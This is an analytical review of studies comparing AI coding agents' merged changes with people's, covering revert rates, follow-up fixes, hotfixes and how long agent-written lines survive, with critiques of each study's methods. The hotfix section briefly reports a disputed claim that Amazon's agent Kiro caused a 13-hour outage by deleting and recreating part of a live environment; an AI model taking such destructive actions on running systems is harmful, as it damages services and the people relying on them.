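Khosravani and Mockus compared agents' commits with people's commits in the same projects. Their revert rates come from the October 2025 snapshot of World of Code. They don't describe how they linked reverts to the original commits or how long after each commit they looked for reverts.

Claude Code's revert rate was 1.1%, compared with 1.6% for people in the same projects. Aider's was 0.17%, compared with 0.90% for people. OpenHands, an open-source agent that commits from its own account, had a higher revert rate than people, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%.

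The revert rate for human changes is almost twice as high in projects that use Claude Code as in projects that use Aider, so whether an agent does better than people can depend on which projects the people work in. OpenHands has a lower revert rate than people do in Claude Code projects, and Claude Code has a higher rate than people do in Aider projects.

Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands has a higher rate because developers often use it in new projects, where they experiment more. Since the human commits come from the same projects, this explanation holds only if OpenHands wrote a larger share of the commits in the experimental projects than in the established ones. That could easily happen if the researchers pooled all the commits before calculating the rates.

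Aider's low revert rate may understate its mistakes. Developers can delete an unwanted commit from their own computer before sharing it, and the public history then contains neither the mistake nor a revert. If Aider's users do this more often than other developers, its commits will appear more reliable than they are.

### Evidence from Microsoft, Google and Meta

Studies of a single organisation avoid some of the differences between projects. Microsoft published figures for dotnet/runtime, the public repository for the core of its .NET programming platform. Between May 19, 2025 and March 22, 2026, the team merged 535 pull requests by Copilot's coding agent and reverted 3 of them (0.6%), compared with 33 of the 4,251 other pull requests (0.8%). To find the reverts, Microsoft searched for merged pull requests that had "revert" in the title and named another pull request. Microsoft has a commercial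 interest in the result because it owns GitHub, which sells Copilot.

If Copilot's pull requests had been reverted at the same rate as the others, about 4 of them would have been, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few reverts, Copilot's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.6%. The comparison group also includes 666 pull requests by bots, many of them routine library updates. If none of the 33 reverts involved those, the rate for humans alone would be 0.9%.

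The team was stricter with Copilot before the merge. It accepted 68% of the Copilot pull requests it had decided on, compared with 87% of those by Microsoft's developers. About two thirds of the lines Copilot added were test code, compared with half in a sample of human pull requests. Test code is less likely to break the product for users, which may also keep reverts down.

Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, had a better way to identify AI-written code. They work at Google, which sells AI models, and they studied a large company's C++ code from April 2025 to April 2026. The company's tools record whether AI or a person produced each piece of text as developers write it, so the researchers didn't have to search for signatures afterwards. But the records don't separate short autocomplete suggestions from agents' edits.

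The typical monthly revert rate for AI-generated changes was about 0.9 times the human rate. This is somewhat surprising, because the AI-generated changes were larger, with a median of 89 changed lines against 33 for human changes. But before the merge, AI-generated changes had about 1.3 times as many build failures and almost twice as many review comments that developers had to resolve. Tran and colleagues conclude that automated checks and reviewers caught most serious errors in time. If so, the low revert rate partly reflects the reviewers' work and could rise if a company reviewed less. The paper compares revert rates only as a ratio, so the difference could be many reverts or very few.

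*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, by Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), describes RADAR, a system that checks whether a change is eligible, estimates its risk, and has an AI reviewer read it. Changes that pass can merge without a person reading them first. The 535,290 changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the rate of production incidents (failures in live services).

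These figures compare low-risk changes with all the rest, not agents with people. Some of RADAR's changes come from human developers, and others from fixed scripts that involve no AI. RADAR also selects directly for safety. Adams and colleagues say its risk score can, for example, catch 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging only 10% of all changes. The unflagged changes would then cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones, even if Meta reviewed both groups in the same way. Meta's AI agent works from preset prompts, and changes from a prompt can go through RADAR only if that prompt's changes had no incidents and few reverts in the previous 60 days.

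The one-third figure may also be too favourable because it includes all the changes that RADAR reviewed, although RADAR merged only 331,720 of them. Developers can't revert a change that never merged. Some of the rest probably merged after a person reviewed them, but if none of them did, the revert rate would be just over half that of other changes.

### Companies that use more AI

Two vendors have compared companies rather than individual changes. One of them, Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, grouped companies by the share of their engineers who used AI coding tools at least three days a week. In its March 2026 report, pull request revert rates were 16% to 19% higher in groups with more of these frequent users than in the baseline group. The difference was only 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points, which implies a baseline revert rate of about 0.6%. Jellyfish notes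 that the gap had grown recently because the baseline rate fell, not because heavy AI users reverted more.

The company that makes Cursor has published a more favourable result. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. After Cursor made its agent the default, companies that already used the product merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend in companies that didn't use it, and their revert rate didn't change significantly. According to LeadDev, that estimate is based on only 24 organisations using Cursor, so a rise as small as the one Jellyfish reported could easily have gone undetected.

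Neither study shows who wrote the changes that developers reverted. A company where most engineers use AI may also release code faster or tolerate more risk. Even with a constant revert rate, a team that merges more changes has more reverts to deal with, about 39% more in the Cursor study.

### Why one human baseline is 42 times another

The table puts the studies that compare individual changes side by side, with Gupta's rates converted to percentages.

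| Study | Unit | How it links reverts | Dates | Agent rate | Comparison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta (vendor) | Pull request | Name of the branch that GitHub's button creates | Merged March 15 to April 14, 2026; followed for under two months | 0.12% Codex, 0.18% Claude, 0.34% Cursor, 0.35% Devin | 0.27%, people |
| Microsoft (vendor) | Pull request in one repository | "Revert" in the title and a reference to the original | May 19, 2025 to March 22, 2026 | 0.6% Copilot | 0.8%, people and bots |
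| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit | Not described | October 2025 snapshot | 0.17% Aider, 1.1% Claude Code, 1.38% OpenHands | 0.90%, 1.6% and 1.03%, people in the same projects |
| Kraishan | Pull request | Revert-style message on a later commit to the most-edited file | December 24, 2024 to July 30, 2025; followed for 90 days | 6.1% Codex, 10.5% Claude Code, 11.4% Cursor, 12.5% Copilot, 14.5% Devin | 11.5%, people |
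| Tran and colleagues (Google) | C++ change | Not described | April 2025 to April 2026 | About 0.9 times the human rate | No absolute rate given |
| Adams and colleagues (Meta) | Change reviewed by RADAR | Not described | Not given | A third of the rate for other changes, whoever wrote them | No absolute rate given |

Kraishan's human rate of 11.5% is about 42 times Gupta's 0.27%. The longer follow-up explains only a little of the difference. In the projects that Shimagaki and colleagues studied, half of all reverts came within 1 to 35 days, depending on the project, so following changes for 90 days instead of a few weeks might double the count where reverts are slow and barely change it where they are fast. Gupta's rule also misses reverts made without the revert button, and his data come from a different set of projects. But Microsoft's title search, which doesn't depend on the button,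 found a human rate only about three times Gupta's.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from unrelated reverts in Kraishan's data. Suppose that 1.6% of all commits are reverts, in line with the highest human rate that Khosravani and Mockus found. A file that receives eight more commits within 90 days then has about a 12% chance of receiving at least one revert, whether or not that revert is related to the original pull request. The typical human pull request in Kraishan's data was followed by only about three commits to its main file, but a few busy files can receive many more and raise the average considerably.

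This also casts doubt on Kraishan's finding that people's changes are reverted about twice as often as Codex's (11.5% versus 6.1%). If the true human revert rate was 1.6%, unrelated reverts made up roughly 10 of the 11.5 percentage points. The same rate of unrelated reverts would put Codex at about 10% even if nobody had ever reverted a Codex change. Even if the true human rate was 5%, the highest that Shimagaki and colleagues found, unrelated reverts would make up 6.5 points, which is still more than Codex's total.

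So the files that Codex edited must have received fewer unrelated reverts, which doesn't measure the quality of Codex's code. Those files didn't receive fewer commits overall, so a more likely explanation is that developers in those projects revert less often or write different commit messages when they do.

### Which agents do better or worse than people

The table below shows each agent's revert rate divided by the human rate from the same study, so 1 means the same rate as people. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain. Khosravani and Mockus give no confidence intervals, so their figures have no asterisks. Microsoft's comparison group includes bots.

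| Agent | Gupta | Kraishan | Khosravani and Mockus | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.44 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Claude Code | 0.66 | 0.91* | 0.68 | – |
| Cursor | 1.25* | 0.99* | – | – |
| Copilot | – | 1.09* | – | 0.72* |
| Devin | 1.29* | 1.26 | – | – |
| Aider | – | – | 0.18 | – |
| OpenHands | – | – | 1.34 | – |

The best-supported result is that developers revert Claude Code's changes less often than people's. Two studies found a rate about a third lower, one using pull requests at private companies in 2026 and the other using commits to public projects up to late 2025. Kraishan found a smaller difference, but it rests on only 267 pull requests, so it doesn't contradict them. The lower rate may be due more to the developers than to the agent, because Gupta found a much smaller gap among developers who worked both with and without an agent. That smaller gap probably applies mostly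 to Claude, which wrote 82% of the agent pull requests in Gupta's main count.

Codex's changes were reverted less often than people's in both studies that cover it, but Kraishan's method has problems, so the main evidence is Gupta's 31 reverts. Devin's changes were reverted more often than people's in both studies, although chance could explain Gupta's result and the choice of projects could explain Kraishan's. The difference between the two agents is clearer, as Devin's revert rate was 2.9 times Codex's in Gupta's data and 2.4 times in Kraishan's. Devin's seven-day churn was also more than twice Codex's.

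Neither Cursor nor Copilot differs clearly from people in any of these studies, and Aider and OpenHands appear in only one. The absolute differences are also small. By Gupta's figures, a team that merges 1,000 pull requests a month would revert about one if Codex wrote them all and three or four if Devin did.

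## How often do merged agent changes need a follow-up fix, and who writes it?

In popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025, about 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a follow-up fix within 30 days. Most studies found much lower revert rates, between 0.1% and 1.4%, so follow-up fixes seem to be more common than reverts. The most careful comparison found that agents' changes needed fixes more often than people's, while a company study that ran until April 2026 found no clear difference. Both results depend heavily on which fixes the researchers could see.

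### From candidate fixes to verified ones

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests from 891 repositories, dated December 24, 2024 to July 30, 2025. They dropped those merged in the last 30 days of that period, which left 4,505. Of these, 22.9% had a candidate fix, meaning a later pull request that passed the four filters described earlier, which select fixes to at least one of the same files within 30 days.

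The researchers then checked whether each candidate repaired something the original had introduced. Two of them independently labelled the same 50 pairs as direct fixes, related changes or unrelated changes, using the titles, descriptions, commit messages and diffs. They agreed on whether the pair was a direct fix in 45 of the 50 cases (Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They used those 45 pairs to develop an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which labelled the remaining 2,510 agent pairs and 2,206 human pairs. In total, 203 agent changes, or 4.5%, had a verified fix.

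| Agent | Changes followed for 30 days | With a candidate fix | With a verified fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,049 | 24.8% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 153 | 15.7% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 1,519 | 21.5% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 721 | 23.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 63 | 4.8% | 3.2% |

Codex's changes needed more follow-up fixes than Devin's, although Devin's had more reverts in both studies that covered the two agents. The agents worked in different projects, so these differences may have little to do with their code. Claude Code's figure comes from two changes.

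To test the judge, one of the researchers relabelled 50 new agent pairs and 50 new human pairs. In each group, the researcher confirmed 27 of the 30 pairs that the judge had labelled as direct fixes. Correcting for the false positives lowers the overall agent rate from 4.5% to 4.1%.

However, the correction doesn't cover fixes that the judge missed. The judge's kappa of 0.78 on the agent pairs implies that two or three of the 20 rejected pairs that were checked were also direct fixes. The judge rejected more than 2,200 agent pairs, so if it missed fixes at the same rate throughout, the true number could be about twice the number it found. Twenty pairs are too few to be sure, but the first sample also suggests that the judge missed fixes, unless the researchers deliberately picked pairs that looked like fixes. Both researchers saw a direct fix in at least 14 of those 50 pairs (28%), while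 the judge accepted only about 10% of the rest.

### Comparing agents and people in the same repositories

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that verified fixes followed 3.68% of agent changes (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of human changes (95 of 4,063). They cut off both groups at June 28, 2025, because the human pull requests in the AIDev dataset end on that date.

This simple comparison could mislead if agents do most of their work in projects where everyone's code needs more fixes. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio avoids the problem by comparing agents and people inside each repository before combining the results. Suppose there are only two repositories:

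| | Agent changes with a fix | Human changes with a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Repository A | 2 of 100 (2%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Repository B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Both together | 82 of 500 (16.4%) | 14 of 500 (2.8%) |

In each repository, agents' changes need fixes twice as often as people's. Adding the repositories together makes the agents look almost six times worse, because they did most of their work in repository B. The Mantel–Haenszel formula is

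OR = Σ(a × d ÷ n) ÷ Σ(b × c ÷ n)

where, for each repository, *a* and *b* are the agent changes with and without a fix, *c* and *d* are the human changes with and without a fix, and *n* is the total number of changes. Repository A contributes 2 × 396 ÷ 500 = 1.58 to the top sum and 98 × 4 ÷ 500 = 0.78 to the bottom one. Repository B contributes 14.4 and 6.4. The result is 15.98 ÷ 7.18, or 2.2, whereas the odds ratio for the combined totals is 6.8. A repository where only agents or only people work adds nothing to either sum, and neither does one without any fixes.

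In the real data, the odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39) across the 218 repositories with changes from both groups. The combined totals give almost the same ratio, 1.60, so the mix of projects doesn't explain the gap. For candidate fixes before checking, the ratio was 1.41 (1.19 to 1.68), so including fixes the judge missed would probably narrow the gap a little but not close it.

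The gap appeared on the first day after the merge. In both groups, half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

However, the odds ratio mostly describes Devin and the earliest Codex changes. A change had to merge by about May 29, 2025 to have 30 days of follow-up before the cut-off, and Codex had appeared less than two weeks before that date. Only four Cursor changes qualified, and no Copilot change had a verified fix.

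### Who opens the fix

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted 263 verified fixes to agents' changes over the full period, as some changes needed more than one fix. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of these fixes. People opened 89.1% of the 110 verified fixes to people's changes.

| Author of the original | Opened by a person | Opened by the same agent | Opened by another agent or a bot | Verified fixes |
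|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 38.4% | 59.2% | 2.4% | 125 |
| Devin | 23.9% | 72.7% | 3.4% | 88 |
| Copilot | 5.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 40 |
| Cursor | 0% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 8 |
| Claude Code | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2 |
| All agents | 27.4% | 69.6% | 3.0% | 263 |

"The same agent" means the same product. If a developer notices a bug in Devin's code and asks Devin to fix it, the fix counts as Devin's, so these figures don't show that agents find their own mistakes. However, agents wrote every commit in 76.4% of the fixes they opened, compared with 54.1% of all their merged pull requests. These percentages exclude Codex, because its commits carry the developer's name.

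The reported share of fixes written by people is probably too low, because a fix could count only if it was in AIDev. The dataset includes every agent pull request that its search could recognise but only a sample of people's, averaging about eight per repository over six months. For comparison, people and bots merged 4,251 pull requests in dotnet/runtime in ten months. The human sample also stops on June 28, so a person's fix in July could not count. This may be why Copilot appears to have repaired nearly all of its own faults. All 40 of its verified fixes were for changes merged after late May, when part of the 30-day window usually fell after the human sample ended.

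The missing fixes also affect the comparison between agents and people. People write most of the fixes to people's changes, so leaving out human fixes lowers the human rate more than the agent rate. If AIDev contains only half of the fixes that people wrote, adding the other half, with the same split between authors as in the full data, would raise the rates to about 4.7% for agents and 4.4% for people, removing most of the gap. If it contains less than half, agents' changes could need fixes less often than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues applied the same filters to both groups, but that doesn't correct for fixes that were never in the data.

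### More commits before the merge, more fixes after it

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also looked for warning signs that a reviewer could have seen at merge time. Across all projects, agent changes that later needed a fix had slightly shorter reviews and fewer review items than the others. Within a repository, after adjusting for the number of files, the clearest sign was the number of commits. A pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. By the same model, a pull request with three commits has about 1.7 times the odds of one with a single commit.

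Changes with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a follow-up fix. The pattern across projects is the opposite, with more fixes overall in projects that review lightly. The higher odds for heavily reviewed changes are more likely due to task difficulty, since hard tasks take more attempts and more discussion and still leave more faults behind, while closer review is unlikely to create bugs.

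### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's "created-by-ai" label. The share that received any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, so more faulty code could have reached the product.

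For each change merged after the announcement, the researchers checked whether its author opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository within seven days. They compared AI-labelled changes with the same author's other changes in the same month, adjusting for size. Authors opened a bug-fix pull request 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled change, on top of a base rate of 45.5%.

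This result could mean that the AI-labelled code had more bugs, or that the developers who made these changes were busier, so some of their later bug fixes followed by coincidence. He and colleagues therefore repeated the test with new-feature pull requests, which a bug in the earlier change should not cause. This placebo outcome measures how much follow-up work increases for reasons other than bugs. New-feature pull requests were also more common after AI-labelled changes, by 4.8 points. Beyond that increase, the researchers estimated the difference in bug fixes at 0.3 points after seven days (p = 0.78) and 0.6 points after 14 days (p = 0.63). Both differences could easily be due to chance.

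The placebo removes the effect of anything that increases fixes and features equally, such as a busy week. It can also hide real faults. If an agent leaves out part of a feature and the developer adds it in a pull request titled "Add missing date filter", the repair may count as a new feature. The researchers had to classify pull requests by title and branch name, and a third didn't match any type.

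The link between a change and the later fix is also very loose. Nearly half of all changes had a bug fix by the same author within a week, about ten times the share of agent changes that had a verified fix within a month in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data. Most of these bug fixes must have been unrelated to the earlier change, which makes a small increase hard to detect. The p-value at seven days implies a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, while the gap between agents and people in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data was only 1.3 points over 30 days. The company's data, which don't count fixes by colleagues, are good evidence against a large increase in fixes by the same author, but they can't rule out an increase of 1.3 points.

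Bug-fix pull requests grew faster than the company's other pull requests. He and colleagues estimate from their model that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They didn't have the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old bugs.

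### Tracing people's bug fixes back to agents

Khosravani and Mockus took human-written bug fixes from the October 2025 snapshot of World of Code and blamed each bug on the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the agent's share of those blamed commits by its share of all commits in the project. If Claude Code wrote 30% of a project's commits but 10% of the blamed ones, its ratio would be 0.33.

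The actual ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. All three agents appeared before bug fixes less often than chance would predict, which Khosravani and Mockus see as evidence that agents don't introduce more bugs than people.

But these ratios leave out every fix that an agent wrote. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, people opened 27.4% of the fixes to agents' changes, compared with 89.1% of the fixes to people's changes. If agents and people introduced bugs equally often and those shares applied here, counting only people's fixes would produce a ratio of about 0.31 for an agent that wrote few of a project's commits, and 0.39 for one that wrote 30% of them. If AIDev is missing half of people's fixes, the 0.31 would rise only to about 0.46. So the low ratios could largely be due to agents fixing their own code.

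The validation against line-by-line SZZ doesn't settle the question either, because few of its cases involved agents. Khosravani and Mockus consider these ratios the weakest of their quality measures.

### Follow-ups that name the agent's pull request

When a developer mentions one pull request in another, GitHub adds the mention to the timeline of the pull request mentioned. Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, collected these mentions for the 33,596 agent pull requests in the curated subset of the AIDev dataset, from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these pull requests, 4.2% had at least one mention. People's pull requests or commits accounted for 1,922 of the 2,010 mentions, and agents' for the other 88. The researchers classified all 88 agent mentions and a sample of 125 human ones, 25 for each of the five agents.

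| Purpose of the mention | From agents | From people |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a problem | 46% | 30% |
| Revert the change | 11% | 9% |
| Retire some of its code | 11% | 2% |
| Add to or update the code | 27% | 48% |
| Give context | 4% | 9% |

In one case, an agent's pull request fixed a type conversion error in the pull request numbered just before it. Of the agents' 88 mentions, 84 referred to work by the same agent.

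Agents' mentions were more likely to be fixes, but people made far more mentions. If the shares in the sample held for all mentions, people would have made about 580 fixes and agents about 40, which looks like the reverse of the 69.6% that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. This estimate is rough because the sample gives each agent equal weight. But GitHub's timeline includes people's work whether or not AIDev sampled it, so the result supports the suspicion that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data is missing many human fixes.

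Some of those "human" fixes probably came from agents too. Khemissi and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in roughly half of people's mentions, though their paper gives the share as both 43.4% and 56.6%. Some mentions may also concern pull requests that had not merged yet. Codex made all of its mentions within an hour of the original pull request, and Devin made 96% of its mentions in that time.

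### Why the results can differ

The four studies cover different parts of the follow-up work.

| Study | Dates | Fixes by agents | Fixes by people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged by late May 2025 for the comparison | Those in AIDev | Only those in AIDev's human sample | 1.62 times the human odds of a fix |
| He and colleagues | June 2025 to April 2026 | Only under the original author's account | Only by the original author | 0.3 points more fixes after the placebo adjustment, which could be chance |
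| Khosravani and Mockus | October 2025 snapshot | Excluded | Included | Agents' commits came before fixes 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as expected |
| Khemissi and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | Only if they named the original | Only if they named the original | No comparison with people's changes |

The three studies' results could all fit if agents' changes need slightly more fixes than people's and agents write many of those fixes themselves. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would find a higher rate for agents because their data include most agent-written fixes. Khosravani and Mockus would find a low ratio because they exclude those fixes, and He and colleagues might not notice the small increase among so many unrelated bug fixes. The results are also compatible with no difference between agents and people, if AIDev is missing enough of the fixes that people wrote. They are harder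 to reconcile with agents' changes needing several times as many fixes as people's.

### Hotfixes

None of these studies separates hotfixes from ordinary repairs, because a repository doesn't normally record whether a bug had already reached users. To link a hotfix to an agent, a researcher would need the incident record, the log of which release was running at the time, an investigation that identified the faulty change, and reliable evidence of who wrote that change. For pull request 412, the researcher would have to trace the failed nightly report to the release with the new date format, and then to the agent's branch. Companies usually keep most of these records private. Meta does link incidents to individual changes, but its published figures for RADAR compare low-risk changes with all others, not agents with people.

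*The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing engineering teams, compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest. It uses about two years of data from 22,000 developers, analysed in March 2026. Incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in the high-use quarters, and monthly incidents were 57.9% higher.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If both described the same teams' totals, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet Faros AI also reports that each developer merged 16.2% more of them. Faros may have averaged the percentage changes across teams, in which case a few teams that started with very few incidents could have had a large effect. Faros didn't trace incidents to individual changes. It found that agents working without a person to start the task opened fewer than 1% of pull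 requests, so the figures mainly concern developers who use AI tools.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code. This figure is a share of organizations, so it doesn't show how often a merged change causes an outage.

The well-known outages aren't clear examples of merged agent changes that needed a fix, either. Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025 by deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon disputes this and blames human error. Even if the report is right, Kiro acted directly on a running system, and there was no merged pull request to fix.

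In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week, including one that lasted six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents described a trend of incidents linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause.

Urgent fixes can also cause outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reported that some of the US outages in November 2026 came from patches for security flaws that AI had found. AI's reported role was finding the flaws, so these cases don't show that an agent wrote the patches.

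## How long do lines written by agents last?

In public projects, roughly three quarters of the lines that agents added in 2025 and early 2026 were unchanged when researchers stopped tracking them. Two studies compared individual lines written by agents and by people in the same repositories. One found that agents' lines lasted slightly longer, and the other found no clear difference. Their findings differ more on why lines were edited, since only one found that agents' lines needed noticeably more bug fixes.

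### Where the worry about disposable code came from

Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, reported that developers were rewriting new code sooner than before. They work for GitClear and its parent company, which sell code analytics, and they analyzed 153 million changed lines from GitClear's customers and popular open-source projects. Churn, the share of lines that developers reverted or updated within two weeks, was 3.3% in 2020, 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023, and they projected 7.1% for 2024. They described churned code as work that was incomplete or wrong when its author submitted it. Rahman and colleagues use the term "disposable code hypothesis" for the resulting concern that teams merge AI-written code quickly and soon have to change or delete it.

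However, GitClear's figures cover all code, and it didn't know which lines AI had written. The case against AI depends on churn having risen at the same time as the use of GitHub Copilot. Harding and Kloster calculated a correlation of 0.98 between the two, but they assumed the Copilot figures (0% of developers in 2021, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023). Over so few years, almost anything that grew quickly in 2023 would correlate with churn about as well. Copilot was also mainly an autocomplete tool at the time, and the agents covered here came later.

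In the same report, 71.3% of the lines that developers updated or deleted in 2023 were less than two weeks old, up from 65.9% in 2020. This is a percentage of changed lines, not of all new code, so it also rises if developers simply spend less time on old code.

GitClear's later research measures AI use directly. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code to sort 2,172 developer-weeks from September to December 2025 by how much AI the developer used. The last column below divides Harding's churn figures by the number of commits.

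| AI use that week | Churned lines per week | Commits per week | Churned lines per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Regular | 87 | 22.5 | 3.9 |
| Heaviest | 173 | 61 | 2.8 |

Regular users churned over nine times as many lines as non-users, but they also produced about four times as much work. The heaviest users churned less per commit than regular users. This would be unexpected if AI itself caused the churn, but there were few users in the heaviest group.

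Harding thinks most of the gap in output comes from who uses AI and when, since senior engineers and startups adopted it early and developers use it more in busy weeks. Regular users produced only about 25% more than they had a year earlier. The gap in churn might also shrink if developers were compared with their own earlier work. Harding also now says churn has many causes, including indecision about what the product should do. These figures still cover everything a developer wrote, with or without AI.

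A third report, by GitClear and GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) quotes Harding as saying that churn rose "only somewhat", apparently less than the doubling projected in 2024. The same research found that edits to code untouched for more than a year had fallen by 74% since 2023. If developers are neglecting old code, lines will last longer even if they are no better.

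### Measuring the lifetime of a line

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for measuring how long something lasts before a particular event. For code, researchers measure how long a line lasts after its pull request merges, usually until someone first changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends. Statisticians call these lines censored, because researchers might know that a line lasted at least 90 days, but not how much longer it will last.

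Suppose researchers follow 1,000 new lines. Developers modify 50 of them by day 7. Another 200 then leave observation, because they merged only a week before the study ended. Of the remaining 750, developers modify 40 by day 30. The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the shares that survived each period:

S(30) = (1 − 50 ÷ 1,000) × (1 − 40 ÷ 750) = 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90

So an estimated 90% of lines survive for 30 days. Counting the 200 censored lines as survivors would give 91%, which is too high because nobody watched them after the first week. Leaving them out would give 89%, which is too low because they did survive that week. The errors are small here, but they can be much larger when most of the agents' code is new and most of the human code is older. The method assumes that the censored lines would have changed at the same rate as the lines still under observation.

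Researchers usually compare agents with people using a Cox model. It estimates the hazard, which is the rate at which the lines that are still unmodified get modified at a given moment:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × agent + other factors)

Here *agent* is 1 for an agent's line and 0 for a person's, and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which can rise and fall over time. The hazard ratio is exp(β). Researchers can give every repository its own baseline, so the model compares an agent's lines only with people's lines in the same project.

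A hazard ratio of 0.83 means that agents' lines change at a 17% lower rate than people's lines, not that they last 17% longer or that 17% fewer of them change. If developers have modified 34.5% of people's lines by a certain date, a ratio of 0.83 implies that they have modified about 30% of agents' lines (1 − 0.655^0.83). A single ratio describes the whole period only if the gap stays the same over time, and it often doesn't.

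### Why a modified line is not a reverted line

A line can be changed or removed for reasons unrelated to any fault in it. Suppose pull request 412 added the JSON export in 40 new lines. The table shows five things that could later happen to those lines.

| Later change | Lines of number 412 that end | Was something wrong with number 412? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer corrects the quotation marks | 2 | Yes |
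| A colleague adds a spreadsheet option and reworks some shared code | 5 | No |
| A formatting tool changes the indentation of the whole file | 40 | No |
| A developer adds a missing error message on new lines | 0 | Yes |
| A developer reverts the pull request | 40 | Usually |

A simple survival analysis counts the new indentation and the revert the same way, because it records all 40 lines as gone in both cases. Like SZZ, it does not detect the missing error message, because the fix only adds lines.

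Studies need to count deletions, corrections and extensions separately. A deletion may remove an unrequested addition, but it may also remove a feature that the company no longer sells. A correction is better evidence of a fault. An extension can mean that the agent left something out, or that the code was useful enough to build on. If researchers combine all three, a decrease in harmless changes can hide an increase in corrections.

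Git normally shows a changed line as one deleted line and one added line, so a researcher counting deletions needs a rule for deciding whether the added line replaced the deleted one.

### Lines followed until the end of 2025

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until December 31, 2025. The pull requests came from AIDev and dated from December 2024 to July 2025. The researchers excluded third-party code and automatically generated files, which projects often replace in bulk.

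A few very large pull requests contain a large share of the lines. Devin's largest added 41.6% of all the lines attributed to Devin. The researchers weighted every pull request equally in their main analysis so that these few would not determine the result.

| Author | Pull requests | Lines modified by December 31, 2025 | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,327 | 34.5% | 1 |
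| All agents | 1,467 | 28.0% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
| Codex | 491 | 24.4% | 0.69 (0.57–0.84) |
| Copilot | 489 | 22.5% | 0.75 (0.59–0.94) |
| Devin | 412 | 38.0% | 0.96 (0.82–1.11) |
| Cursor | 44 | 35.0% | 1.81 (0.91–3.60) |
| Claude Code | 31 | 30.5% | 1.66 (0.81–3.41) |

The lower rate comes from Codex and Copilot. Cursor and Claude Code show the opposite result, but from so few pull requests that it could be due to chance.

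In the first weeks after a merge, the period that matters for the worry about disposable code, agents' and people's lines were modified at almost the same rate. The hazard ratio for all agents' lines relative to people's was 1.01 in the first 14 days (0.83 to 1.23), 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. Within the first 14 days, developers modified 9.6% of people's lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 8.3% of those from the other four agents. Over the first 90 days, an agent's line stayed unmodified for an average of 0.8 days longer than a person's, a difference that could easily be chance.

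The later advantage could be partly due to timing. The median merge date was June 18, 2025 for pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and April 9 for those from people and Devin, so a line's third month fell at a different point in the project's schedule. Among pull requests merged on or after May 16, 2025, Devin's lines also lasted longer than people's, with a hazard ratio of 0.61. In a comparison limited to pull requests from the same repository and month, the hazard ratio for the other four agents was 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24). This estimate is imprecise because few repositories had pull requests from both agents and people in the same month.

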